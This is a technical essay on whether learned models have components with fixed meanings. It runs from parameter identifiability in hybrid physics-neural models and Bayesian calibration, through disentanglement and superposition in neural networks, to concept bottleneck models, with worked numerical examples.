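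Yin and colleagues proved that this rule gives a unique answer under mild conditions. The fitted equation is then the one in its family closest to the true behaviour, and the network models the remainder. But the closest equation may have the wrong parameters.

Suppose the truth is y = 2x + x³, where 2x is the mechanism that θ describes and x³ is an effect that nobody knew about. The measured values of x are spread evenly between −1 and 1. For a perfect fit, the network must supply

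g(x) = (2 − θ)x + x³

Over this range x² averages 1/3, x⁴ averages 1/5, and x⁶ averages 1/7. The average squared size of g is therefore

(2 − θ)²/3 + 2(2 − θ)/5 + 1/7

This is lowest when 2 − θ = −3/5, or θ = 2.6, where the average is 0.023. At the true value of 2 the average is 0.143, so minimising the penalty gives the wrong value. This happens because x³ and x rise and fall together, so a steeper straight line can fit part of the cubic term.

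The value 2.6 is the slope of the straight line through the origin that comes closest to the data, and an ordinary regression with no network gives exactly the same slope. Adding the network makes the predictions perfect but does not improve the estimate of θ. The slope also depends on where the measurements were taken, which a physical constant should not. If x runs from −L to L, the slope is 2 + 0.6L², so doubling the range from L = 1 to L = 2 changes it from 2.6 to 4.4.

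A small correction g doesn't mean that θ is accurate either. At θ = 2.6, which is 30 per cent too high, the average square of g is only 1 per cent of the average square of y.

APHYNITY did much better than this in the paper that introduced it, which tested it on simulated systems with known parameters. One was a pendulum with friction, and the equation included its natural frequency but left out the friction. Fitting the equation alone gave a parameter error of 13.2 per cent, and adding the penalised network reduced it to 4.0 per cent. For a damped wave, the error fell from 10.4 to 0.31 per cent. For two substances that spread and react with each other, with an equation that described only the spreading, it fell from 67.6 to 2.3 per cent. In this last case, a network without the penalty reduced the error to 6.4 per cent.

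The pendulum shows why parameters are easier to recover in these cases than in the cubic. Friction depends on speed, and the pendulum passes through most angles about as often in one direction as in the other. The missing force therefore looks very little like the known one, which depends on the angle, so the known force's parameter can absorb little of it. But an equation without friction, fitted to a whole recording, has to change its frequency to limit errors that build up with every swing. Adding the network removes most of the need for that change. It also made the predictions nearly as good as those of the true equation, with a log error of −7.86 against −8.58, where lower is better. A network with no equation reached only −2.84.

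### The simple machine

Statisticians encountered this problem in computer simulations before hybrid neural models became popular. Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan added a term for the model discrepancy. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the mismatch that remains when the simulator has the true parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan's term was a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and it has the same role as the network g.

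Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) tested this approach on a simple machine that turns effort x into work y. The simulator is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before losses and has a true value of 0.65. Friction makes the real output 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which is slightly less than 0.65x at low effort and clearly less at high effort. O'Hagan (2015) gives the estimates of β without a discrepancy term in his slides on the study, *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, with standard deviations in brackets.

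| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data reduced the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. In the middle column, the true value of 0.65 is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than 6 with 91. The estimate also depends on the range, as it did in the cubic example, and is closest to the true value where effort is low and friction matters least.

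With the Gaussian process added, the range of plausible values for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still excluded the true value, 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were correct and improved with more measurements. O'Hagan explains that unlimited data would reveal the machine's real curve within that range but still leave β undetermined, because for any β some discrepancy can account for the gap between the equation and the curve.

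Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true value once they added the prior knowledge that friction losses vanish at very low effort and then grow. They required the discrepancy to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The zero slope probably matters most, because it defines β as the slope of the real curve at zero effort. In the cubic example, the slope of g at zero is 2 − θ, so the same condition forces θ to be 2.

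Sometimes even a parameter's true value has to be defined. O'Hagan's other example is an object in a hot medium that warms up and then cools as the medium does. The simulator assumes exponential cooling, but the real cooling follows another law, so no cooling rate in nature corresponds exactly to the parameter. O'Hagan defined its true value as 0.413, from the slope of the curve's logarithm at one particular point. As the observations covered a longer period, the estimate of this rate improved from 0.159 to 0.401, but the estimate of the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, worsened from 10.6 to 12.8.

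### Remedies and the knowledge they need

Plumlee proposed a more automatic fix in *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (2017), requiring the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the change in the simulator's output from a small adjustment of the parameter. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) writes this condition as an integral. In the cubic example, x × g(x) must average zero, so the network cannot contain anything that looks like a change in θ.

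A modeller can also fit the equation alone first, then fit the network to the remaining errors. This stops the network from fitting effects that the equation could explain, but it leaves any bias from the first stage uncorrected. For the pendulum, the 13.2 per cent error would remain.

In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) suggested fixing the average discrepancy at a number chosen in advance, zero by default. Each rule gives the following result for the data y = 2x + x³, where the true θ is 2.

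| Rule for choosing θ | x from −1 to 1 | x from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest average squared g | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| g orthogonal to x | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Equation first, network second | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| g averages zero | any value | any value |
| g is flat at x = 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first three rules agree because, for a straight line, they are the same least-squares calculation in different forms. The fourth rule does not determine θ here, because x and x³ both average zero over these ranges whatever θ is. Li and Xiong's theory excludes such cases.

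Their rule can work well when its assumption is true. In one test, the real system was 3x + sin(2πx), for x between 0 and 1, and the simulator was θx. The sine averages zero over this range. Least squares would give θ = 2.522, while their method gave an average estimate of 2.997 from 31 measurement points.

Li and Xiong also used Plumlee's example of a falling ball. The data are simulated with air resistance and a gravitational acceleration of 10 m/s², but the model fitted to them ignores air resistance. Least squares gives 7.41, because drag slows the ball much as weaker gravity would. Assuming that the discrepancy between the data and the model averages zero over the whole second of the fall gives 7.76. Assuming this only over the first half-second, when the ball is slow and drag is weak, gives 8.94. Getting 10 requires specifying that the ball is on average 0.374 metres higher than the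 model predicts, which means already knowing most of the effect of air resistance. Li and Xiong acknowledge that different constraints amount to different definitions of the parameter.

These remedies differ mainly in what they assume about the missing part. A penalty assumes that it is small, and orthogonality assumes that it doesn't resemble the known part. The flat start worked in the simple machine because it came from an understanding of friction, but such knowledge can be scarce. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models* says that it is often hard to specify so precisely where a theory holds, and builds a discrepancy term from a qualitative idea of where the theory is reliable.

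Extra measurements can replace some of this knowledge if they come from conditions where the unknown effect is weak or absent. With x between −0.1 and 0.1, even least squares gives 2.006 in the cubic example. But small inputs produce small signals, so noise affects the estimate more. In the simple machine, 91 measurements at low effort gave a less biased estimate than the same number over the middle range, but its standard deviation was nearly twice as large. An experimenter might do better to remove the unknown effect, for example by dropping the ball in a vacuum, measure the parameter, and then hold it fixed while the network trains on the ordinary data.

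### Where the network sits in a biological model

The placement of the network can matter as much as any penalty. One of the systems that Loman and Baker describe is a gene whose protein, with concentration X, stimulates its own production. Biologists usually assume an S-shaped formula for production. If a network U(X) replaces the formula, the model becomes

dX/dt = U(X) − d × X

where d is the rate at which the protein breaks down. Adding 0.5 to d and 0.5X to U(X) changes nothing, so the breakdown rate is not identifiable. Now suppose the protein X stimulates production of a second protein, Y:

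dY/dt = U(X) − d × Y

The network receives only X as input. If the data contain two moments with the same X but different amounts of Y, production is equal at both, so the difference in dY/dt comes from breakdown and can be used to calculate d. The network is as flexible as before, but it can no longer fit the breakdown term, because that term depends on Y.

Loman and Baker studied many models of chemical reactions, including gene regulation and the spread of disease. To check a parameter, they held it at each of a range of values, refitted everything else, including the network, and recorded how good the fit could get. If the fit stays equally good along the whole range, the data do not constrain the parameter. They found that replacing part of an equation with a network sometimes has remarkably little effect on how well the data determine the named parameters. Building known constraints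 into the network, such as the rule that a rate never falls as its input rises, could also help substantially. In the self-stimulating gene, this rule would not prevent an overestimate of d, but it would prevent a large underestimate if the data reach the point where production levels off, because the network would have to learn U(X) minus a multiple of X, which would fall there.

To see whether the data also determine the learned function, they trained 100 to 200 versions from different starting points and compared the curves. Comparing the weights would not have helped, because different weights can produce the same function, as they did in the infertility network. Curves that disagree show that the data do not determine the function, but agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because every run may have the same flaw.

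A network can also represent how an instrument's readings depend on the state of the system. *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) gives conditions for recovering both an unknown instrument response and the system's parameters. Recovery can fail because different combinations of the two can produce the same data. For example, a quantity that decays from 1 at rate k and is read directly gives the same readings as one that decays at rate 2k and is measured by an instrument that reports its square root. If the instrument response is unknown, the data would therefore fit any decay rate.

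Both the reaction models of Loman and Baker and the APHYNITY experiments used simulated data, where the right answer is known. On a real cell or machine, the equivalent test would be to measure the named quantity separately and compare the result with the hybrid's estimate. For example, an experimenter could block a protein's production with a drug and time how fast the protein disappears. Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, call for rigorous error bars on the parameters. The comparison needs these error bars, but they can't replace it, since the simple machine's intervals shrank and were still wrong.

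### Predicting outside the data

A true parameter is useful partly because it should still hold under new conditions, where a network has no training data. Takeishi and Kalousis report that their models extrapolated consistently beyond the training data. APHYNITY's predictions of the damped wave stayed accurate past the time span used in training, while those of a network without an equation became inaccurate. Predicting later times is a fairly easy test, since a system can run for longer without entering very different states.

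A harder case is the mirrors in machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. These mirrors have many thin layers that must withstand heat. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) added a term to the fixed-average method to handle more complicated discrepancies. They report accurate predictions for the mirrors at temperatures far beyond the training range, much better than those of existing calibration methods, and attribute this to more accurate physical parameters.

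But the correct parameter alone does not make extrapolation accurate. At an effort of 20, the simple machine produces 6.5 units of work. The simulator predicts 13 with the true β of 0.65, and with the biased estimate of 0.571 it predicts 11.4, which is closer. Adding a Gaussian process won't fix either prediction, because its correction fades to zero far from the data. Li and Xiong's predictions for new conditions also add an estimated discrepancy to the simulator's output, so their success with the mirrors depends on that estimate as well as the parameter. O'Hagan concluded that extrapolation requires even better knowledge of the discrepancy than estimating the parameter does.

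Knowing the true value is useful when conditions change in a way the equation covers. If an engineer lubricates the machine so well that friction almost disappears, its output will be close to 0.65x. The biased estimate would then be 12 per cent too low, and a network trained on the old friction would subtract losses that no longer occur.

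## Why trained networks lack parts with single meanings

Unlike a hybrid model, an ordinary neural network has no named parameters that could lose their meaning. Some of its neurons respond to a single concept, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. There are three main explanations, and each suggests a different remedy. The first is that the next layer can often undo any mixing of the hidden variables, so training does not favor keeping them separate. The second is that a network may store more features than it has dimensions. The third is that a system that stores a vast number of facts may be incomprehensible for that reason alone.

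### Axes that mean nothing

Suppose a network represents pictures of a ball by two activations, z₁ for the ball's size and z₂ for its brightness. Each measures the difference from the average, and the two follow independent normal distributions with a variance of 1. A second network could represent the same pictures by

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. The new variables are also independent and normal, with a variance of 1. If the next layer of the first network computes 3z₁ + z₂, the next layer of the second can get exactly the same number from 2.83u₁ − 1.41u₂. The two networks always agree, but in the second one a larger ball changes both variables, so neither of them means "size".

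*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. The paper's example is word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. There is no reason to expect the seventh number in such a list to mean anything, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. The same is true of the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads and adds to.

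A direction can have a meaning even when the axes have none. In some word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", so one direction appears to represent gender. Rotating the axes changes the numbers that describe this direction but not the direction itself. The symmetry explains why reading the numbers one at a time fails, but it does not settle whether somebody could find meaningful directions.

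Many layers lack this symmetry because they apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each number separately. For a large, dim ball with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, ReLU keeps the size and erases the brightness. In the rotated network, the same ball has u₁ = 0 and u₂ = −1.41, so ReLU erases both size and brightness, and no later layer can recover them. Elhage and colleagues say that such layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the axes matter and training somewhat favors features that line up with them. They reserve the word "neuron" for these axes. Free rotation can't explain cases where a neuron in such a layer responds to several unrelated concepts.

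### Why unlabelled data cannot pick the axes

Researchers hoped that a suitable training method would find the natural axes for layers that had no special ones. They wanted disentangled representations, in which changing one underlying factor, such as the ball's size, would change only one number. Their methods learned from unlabelled pictures, mostly by encouraging the hidden variables to be statistically independent.

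Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work in general. Their theorem concerns two or more independent hidden variables, whose joint probability density is a product of separate densities, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that leave this distribution exactly as it was but mix the variables completely, so that

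∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j

almost everywhere. Each new variable then depends on all the old ones. If one model draws its pictures from z, another can draw the same pictures from f(z) by first reversing f. A method that sees only the pictures has no way to tell the two models apart. Whatever representation it finds must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

The 45-degree rotation is an example of such a function when the variables are normal, but the theorem also covers distributions that change shape under rotation. Suppose size and brightness are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can convert each to the normal value with the same percentile, rotate, and convert back to percentiles. A ball with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 becomes (0.82, 0.18). Raising only its brightness, to 0.9, changes both new variables, giving (0.97, 0.50). Across all the pictures,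 the new variables are still independent and evenly spread.

Locatello and colleagues stress that disentanglement could still succeed in practice if real data have some structure that a method favours. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, combining six methods, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds (a seed sets the random starting point of a training run). The pictures were simple and artificial enough that the true factors were known, so the researchers could score disentanglement in six ways.

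The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

The lucky runs were also hard to recognise without labels, because measures such as how well a model rebuilt its pictures were of little use. Locatello and colleagues also took the setting that had scored best in earlier runs and compared a new run of it with a randomly chosen model. With the same dataset and score, the new run did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the score was different too, which is barely better than chance. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled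 Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled by one score and not by another.

The experiment covers one family of networks on simple pictures, so it can't show that every unsupervised method fails. The theorem is more general, but it only rules out a guarantee of success. Together, they make it unwise to assume that an axis has a single meaning just because the training method encouraged independence.

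### Information that fixes the axes

Independent component analysis is a statistical technique for recovering separate sources from mixtures of them. If the mixtures are plain weighted sums and the sources are not normally distributed, independence is enough to recover the sources, a result that Locatello and colleagues credit to Comon in 1994. For example, two independent, evenly spread variables fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, in which an extreme value of one variable forces the other close to zero, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. Independence is not enough when the mixing can be nonlinear. The detour through percentiles mixes the two variables thoroughly, but the results still fill the square evenly and so remain independent.

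Extra information about the pictures can help restore a unique answer. The table shows how three kinds of information would reveal the rotation in the earlier example of a ball whose size and brightness are normally distributed.

| Extra information | Size and brightness | Rotated variables |
|---|---|---|
| Labels saying which of two studios took each picture; in the second, size has a variance of 4 | Uncorrelated in both studios | Correlation of −0.6 in the second studio |
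| Time order; size has a correlation of 0.9 from one picture to the next, brightness only 0.1 | Neither is correlated with the other's previous value | u₁ has a correlation of −0.4 with the previous u₂ |
| An intervention in which somebody changes only the lamp | One variable changes | Both variables change |

Requiring variables to stay uncorrelated in both studios, or across time, would rule out u₁ and u₂. But this works only if size and brightness change differently between studios or over time. If both become four times as variable in the second studio, or both change equally fast, the rotated variables also pass. These checks also exclude only rotations. Excluding every nonlinear mixture takes stronger assumptions, and Locatello and colleagues cite 2016 results by Hyvärinen and Morioka that use changes over time. They also suggest weaker supervision, such as knowing which pictures belong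 together, and learning by interacting with the objects.

Even a unique solution doesn't include names for its variables, so someone has to look at the pictures to discover that one variable represents the ball's size, and perhaps that it increases as the ball shrinks. The most direct remedy is to label the ball's size in some pictures and train one variable to match the labels. This determines both the axis and the name, but people must decide beforehand what the variables should be.

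### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to show how a network can end up with mixed neurons even where the axes matter. It takes in a list x of n numbers. Each number stands for a feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a mention of a famous person in a text, and is zero when the feature is absent. A matrix W compresses the list into m hidden variables, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. The model then tries to rebuild the list:

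output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, and b adds a constant for each feature. Training adjusts W and b to bring the output as close to x as possible.

Suppose there are three features and only two hidden variables. We can give the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which have length one and are 120 degrees apart, and set b to zero. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so each feature present subtracts half its strength from the other two.

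| Features present | WᵀWx | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model recovers a single feature exactly. When two features are present together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The first hidden variable rises with the first feature and falls with the other two, while the second rises with one feature and falls with another. So neither variable has a single meaning, although each feature has its own direction.

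This arrangement is worthwhile when features are rare. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and has a strength of 1. One alternative is to give the first two features an axis each, ignore the third, and always guess p for it. The average squared error is then p(1 − p). The triangle makes an error only when features coincide. Two features at once cost 0.5 and three cost 3, so its average error is

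3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The two errors are equal when p is one third. When features are present half the time, the triangle's error is larger, at 0.56 against 0.25. When they are present 1 per cent of the time, its error is about 65 times smaller. This is because ignoring a feature causes an error nearly every time it appears, whereas overlap causes one only when two features appear together, which becomes rare much faster than the features themselves.

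The gain depends on ReLU. Without it, the output for a single feature would be 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so every feature would cause an error whenever it appeared. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear model therefore never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. With ReLU, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is present.

Their trained models behaved as expected. With five features in two dimensions, a model trained on features that were always present kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the model stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if they have length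 1, a feature of strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the output for each neighbour. ReLU does not remove this because it is positive, but negative constants in b can. If the directions have a squared length of 1.45 and each constant in b is −0.45, a single feature of strength 1 is recovered exactly, but one of strength 0.5 is recovered as only 0.28.

Two dimensions allow few such arrangements, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, with only slight interference between features. Most neurons would then help represent many features, as both hidden variables do in the triangle.

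Superposition is less certain in large language models. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy model themselves, and they cautioned that it was unclear how far the results would carry over. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. Mixed neurons don't prove it, since they can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. The success of sparse autoencoders, which search activations for directions with single meanings, doesn't prove it either, because such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

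### Superposition and the size of a model

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also connects superposition with the observation that wider language models predict better. It analyses two regimes of the toy model. With weak superposition, the model represents only some features, and its loss (average error) depends on how often the missing ones occur. How quickly the loss falls as the model gets wider therefore depends on how frequency varies across features. With strong superposition, the model represents nearly all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them.

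In the second regime, the loss should be inversely proportional to the width, m, if the features' directions are spread roughly evenly. The squares of a unit vector's components along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared overlap between two of the features' directions then also averages 1/m, and this overlap produces the interference that causes the loss.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a test of this prediction on open language models. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, whereas exact inverse proportion would give 1. With the fitted exponent, doubling the width would reduce the width-dependent part of the loss to 53 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. This is a close match for such a simple model. But the test treats tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads, as the features, and it measures overlaps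 only in the final layer, which turns activations into scores for the next token. According to the survey, this does not identify what happens in the rest of the network. A more demanding test, it suggests, would be changing the network's width or how often the features occur and seeing whether interference predicts the new loss.

A model can also lie between the two regimes. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature in the toy model equal importance and counts how many the model effectively represents. If this number is no greater than the model's width, the directions can all be perpendicular. If it is greater than the width but less than the total number of features, the model represents some features with overlapping directions and leaves others out. So finding overlapping directions in a network does not mean that the network represents every feature.

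If interference does explain the loss, giving every feature its own neuron would require many more neurons. In the triangle, avoiding all overlap requires a third dimension for each group of three features, and overlap saves many more dimensions in wide layers. Barez and colleagues nevertheless think superposition results from permissive architecture and is not inevitable. A designer can limit it, for example by allowing each neuron only a few connections, and then measure how much accuracy the network loses.

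### Mixed features in a restricted design

Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, found that the features of an image classifier called QPM were polysemantic, even though its design seems to avoid superposition, at least in its last step. QPM first computes a small set of features from the picture. Each class uses at most five of them, each with a weight of 1, and its score is the sum of their activations. Every feature has its own axis and its own fixed list of classes.

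There are fewer features than classes, so each feature is used for many classes. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average is about 100. Training only requires a feature to be active whenever a picture belongs to one of its classes. The feature can detect a property that all those classes share, but it can also respond to either of two different properties. One feature in a model of bird species was active for both white seabirds and sparrows, so a photograph of a gull also added to the scores of the sparrows among that feature's classes.

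MonoQPM splits such features after training. For each picture in which a feature matters, it records the fraction of units in each earlier channel that ReLU leaves active. It then reduces each picture's record to one number, groups the pictures into clusters by that number, and uses a standard statistical criterion to decide how many clusters there are. Each cluster becomes a separate concept with its own list of classes. In a test that combined birds with cars, many features were used for both bird and car classes, and the method separated the birds from the cars perfectly without being given labels for which was which.

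Norrenbrock and colleagues used conformal prediction to measure success in a way that did not depend on whether people could name the concepts. In this method, a classifier returns a set of possible classes, and held-out pictures determine how large the sets must be to contain the right class a chosen share of the time. A gull feature that also raises the scores of sparrows tends to make these sets larger. On ImageNet, splitting the features into an average of 4.93 concepts each reduced the sets to 66 per cent of their former size, with the right class included 88 per cent of the time.

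This is good evidence that the features had combined things that were useful to keep apart. It does not show that each piece now has one meaning, because the number of meanings found in a feature depends partly on the method used to count them. For the bird pictures, the standard method found 2.58 concepts per feature, while a variant that used another network's representations of the pictures found 4.26 and produced sets of almost the same quality.

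Splitting also recovered only part of the performance that the restricted design had lost on ImageNet. A combined measure of set size across all coverage levels, where lower is better, fell from 20.46 to 16.45, but the unrestricted network that QPM started from scored 5.49. On the smaller bird and car datasets, the split model did slightly better than the unrestricted one.

Whether the design excludes superposition depends on the definition. Norrenbrock and colleagues use the word to mean computing with overlapping directions, which QPM's last layer does not do. Elhage and colleagues use it whenever there are more features than dimensions, so a last layer with several concepts per axis might still qualify. Under either definition, QPM differs from the triangle. Each feature in the triangle has its own direction, so features are distinguishable when they occur separately. In QPM, seabirds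 and sparrows share one direction, so they are indistinguishable in the final sum. Separating them in MonoQPM requires information from earlier layers, where the design places no limit on superposition. So restricting the last layer, as many readable classifiers do, doesn't by itself give its inputs single meanings.

### How much a predictor has to contain

The third explanation would apply even to a network with fixed axes and no overlap. In 2006 Shane Legg proved that a predictor that can learn all sequences up to some complexity must itself be roughly as complex. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Cole Wyeth summarises the result in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025).

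A predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must be at least nearly that complex. The proof is a diagonal argument, of a kind that Wyeth's essay credits to Putnam. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run the predictor and always print the opposite digit, so that the predictor is wrong at every step. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always expects the last digit to repeat is always wrong on 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The second program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than it is.

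This rules out a short program that can learn everything, but no practical system has to predict every possible sequence. A language model only needs to predict the kinds of text people write, and a short program might have been enough for that. Byrnes's argument about black tires covers this case because it is about the actual world. If the world contains too many facts to enter by hand, programmers have to write an algorithm that learns them. In a comment on Wyeth's essay, Byrnes adds that this algorithm might well be simple and legible, but that the same was true of the learning algorithm behind GPT-3, a language model that people generally consider inscrutable.

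Wyeth applies Legg's result to transformers in a similar way. The code that trains a transformer is fairly short. The trained network answers questions and also learns from the text a user gives it, and the training data have made it far more complicated than the code. Wyeth thinks a short algorithm for intelligence is possible but expects it to change as it learns until it looks like noise. He calls the essay intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support.

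He argues partly that a perfectly compressed file looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a mind full of deep knowledge should therefore look like noise from outside. But trained networks are not perfectly compressed. In the infertility network, one weight could double without visibly changing the predictions. A compressed file is also easy to read for anyone who knows the format and has the program to unpack it.

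The main reply to the argument from quantity is that Legg's result sets a minimum length for a predictor but does not limit how well organised it can be. A telephone directory with ten million entries is too long to memorise, and no short program could print it. Yet each line has one meaning, and anyone who understands the format can find, check or correct an entry. Some participants in the debate had hoped for AI systems like this, in which a learning algorithm would store its concepts in a known format and use them by known rules, even if there were a billion of them.

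This reply is limited because a directory's entries don't interact, whereas a predictor has to combine its knowledge. A billion readable rules could still have effects that nobody foresees. One commenter on Wyeth's essay, who believes that systems with a transparent structure are feasible, concedes that even very simple systems can behave unpredictably. The directory also shows that large, readable stores are possible, but not that a learning algorithm would produce one while predicting as well as current networks do.

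The number of facts a network stores may also be one reason for superposition. Most facts are irrelevant to most inputs, so they are rare in the toy model's sense. If each fact had its own neuron, nearly all of the neurons would be idle at any moment. Storing facts in overlapping directions makes better use of the same neurons, and training that rewards only accurate predictions does not favor the more readable arrangement of one neuron per fact.

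## Training hidden units and weights to carry chosen concepts

If somebody labels the ball's size in a set of pictures and trains one hidden variable to match the labels, that variable gets both an axis and a name. A concept bottleneck model does this with a whole layer of a network. One part, the concept predictor g, turns a picture x into a short list of scores between 0 and 1, one for each concept the designer chose. The other part, the label predictor f, turns the scores into an answer:

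answer = f(g(x))

The picture can affect the answer only through the list of predicted concepts. The concept predictor is usually a large image network whose weights have no names. The label predictor can be as simple as a regression, with a weight for how much a yellow bill counts towards each species.

Researchers built models like this for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, returned to the idea with deep networks and compared three ways of training them. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

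error on the answer + λ × total error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Sequential training first fits g to the concept labels and then trains f on the scores that g produces. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels instead, so f receives g's imperfect scores only when the model is in use.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a model has to tell black-billed cuckoos from yellow-billed ones. Its label predictor computes a total for each species from three concepts:

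black-billed = 4 × "black bill" + 1 × "white underside"

yellow-billed = 4 × "yellow bill" + 1 × "white underside"

A photograph shows a black-billed cuckoo in strong sunlight, and the glare makes its bill look pale. The concept predictor gives 0.2 for a black bill, 0.7 for a yellow bill and 0.9 for a white underside. The totals are 1.7 for the right species and 3.7 for the wrong one, or probabilities of 12 and 88 per cent, so the model predicts the wrong species. Even a person who knows neither species can see from the photograph that the bill is black. She sets "black bill" to 1 and "yellow bill" to 0, which changes the totals to 4.9 and 0.9 and raises the probability of the right species to 98 per cent.

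An ordinary network has no single number for each concept that a person could change. Koh and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a concept from a network's activations, using the activations of a standard bird classifier. The probes got 9 per cent of the concepts wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. Even a perfect probe would not show how to edit the activations so that only one concept changes.

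### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. One used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the CUB dataset, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other used 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. In the X-ray task, the model graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, and the error in the table is the root mean square error on that scale.

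| Training | Wrong bird species | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the knee images, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. This is a favourable case, because radiologists use the same concepts when they assign the grade. On the birds, the bottleneck models made more mistakes than the ordinary network. Learning the concepts still helped when the network did not have to rely on them alone. The lowest error, 16.2 per cent, came from a network that learned to predict the concepts as an extra task but could also use anything else in the picture.

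The concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then reshuffled the backgrounds for testing. The joint model's error was 48.2 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent for the ordinary network. Many species share each concept, so the model sees it against many backgrounds and is less likely to confuse it with any of them.

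The researchers simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when all the concepts were replaced, probably because its label predictor had learned from true values. But correction made a joint knee model with λ set to only 0.01 slightly worse, because its label predictor relied on scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

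Later bird models are not clearly more accurate. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a sequentially trained model identified species correctly 73.75 per cent of the time with all 112 concepts, and 72.09 per cent with only 16. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) got 72.6 per cent from a joint model and 76.9 per cent from a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. They used a different image network from Koh and colleagues, so the lower figures do not mean the method has got worse.

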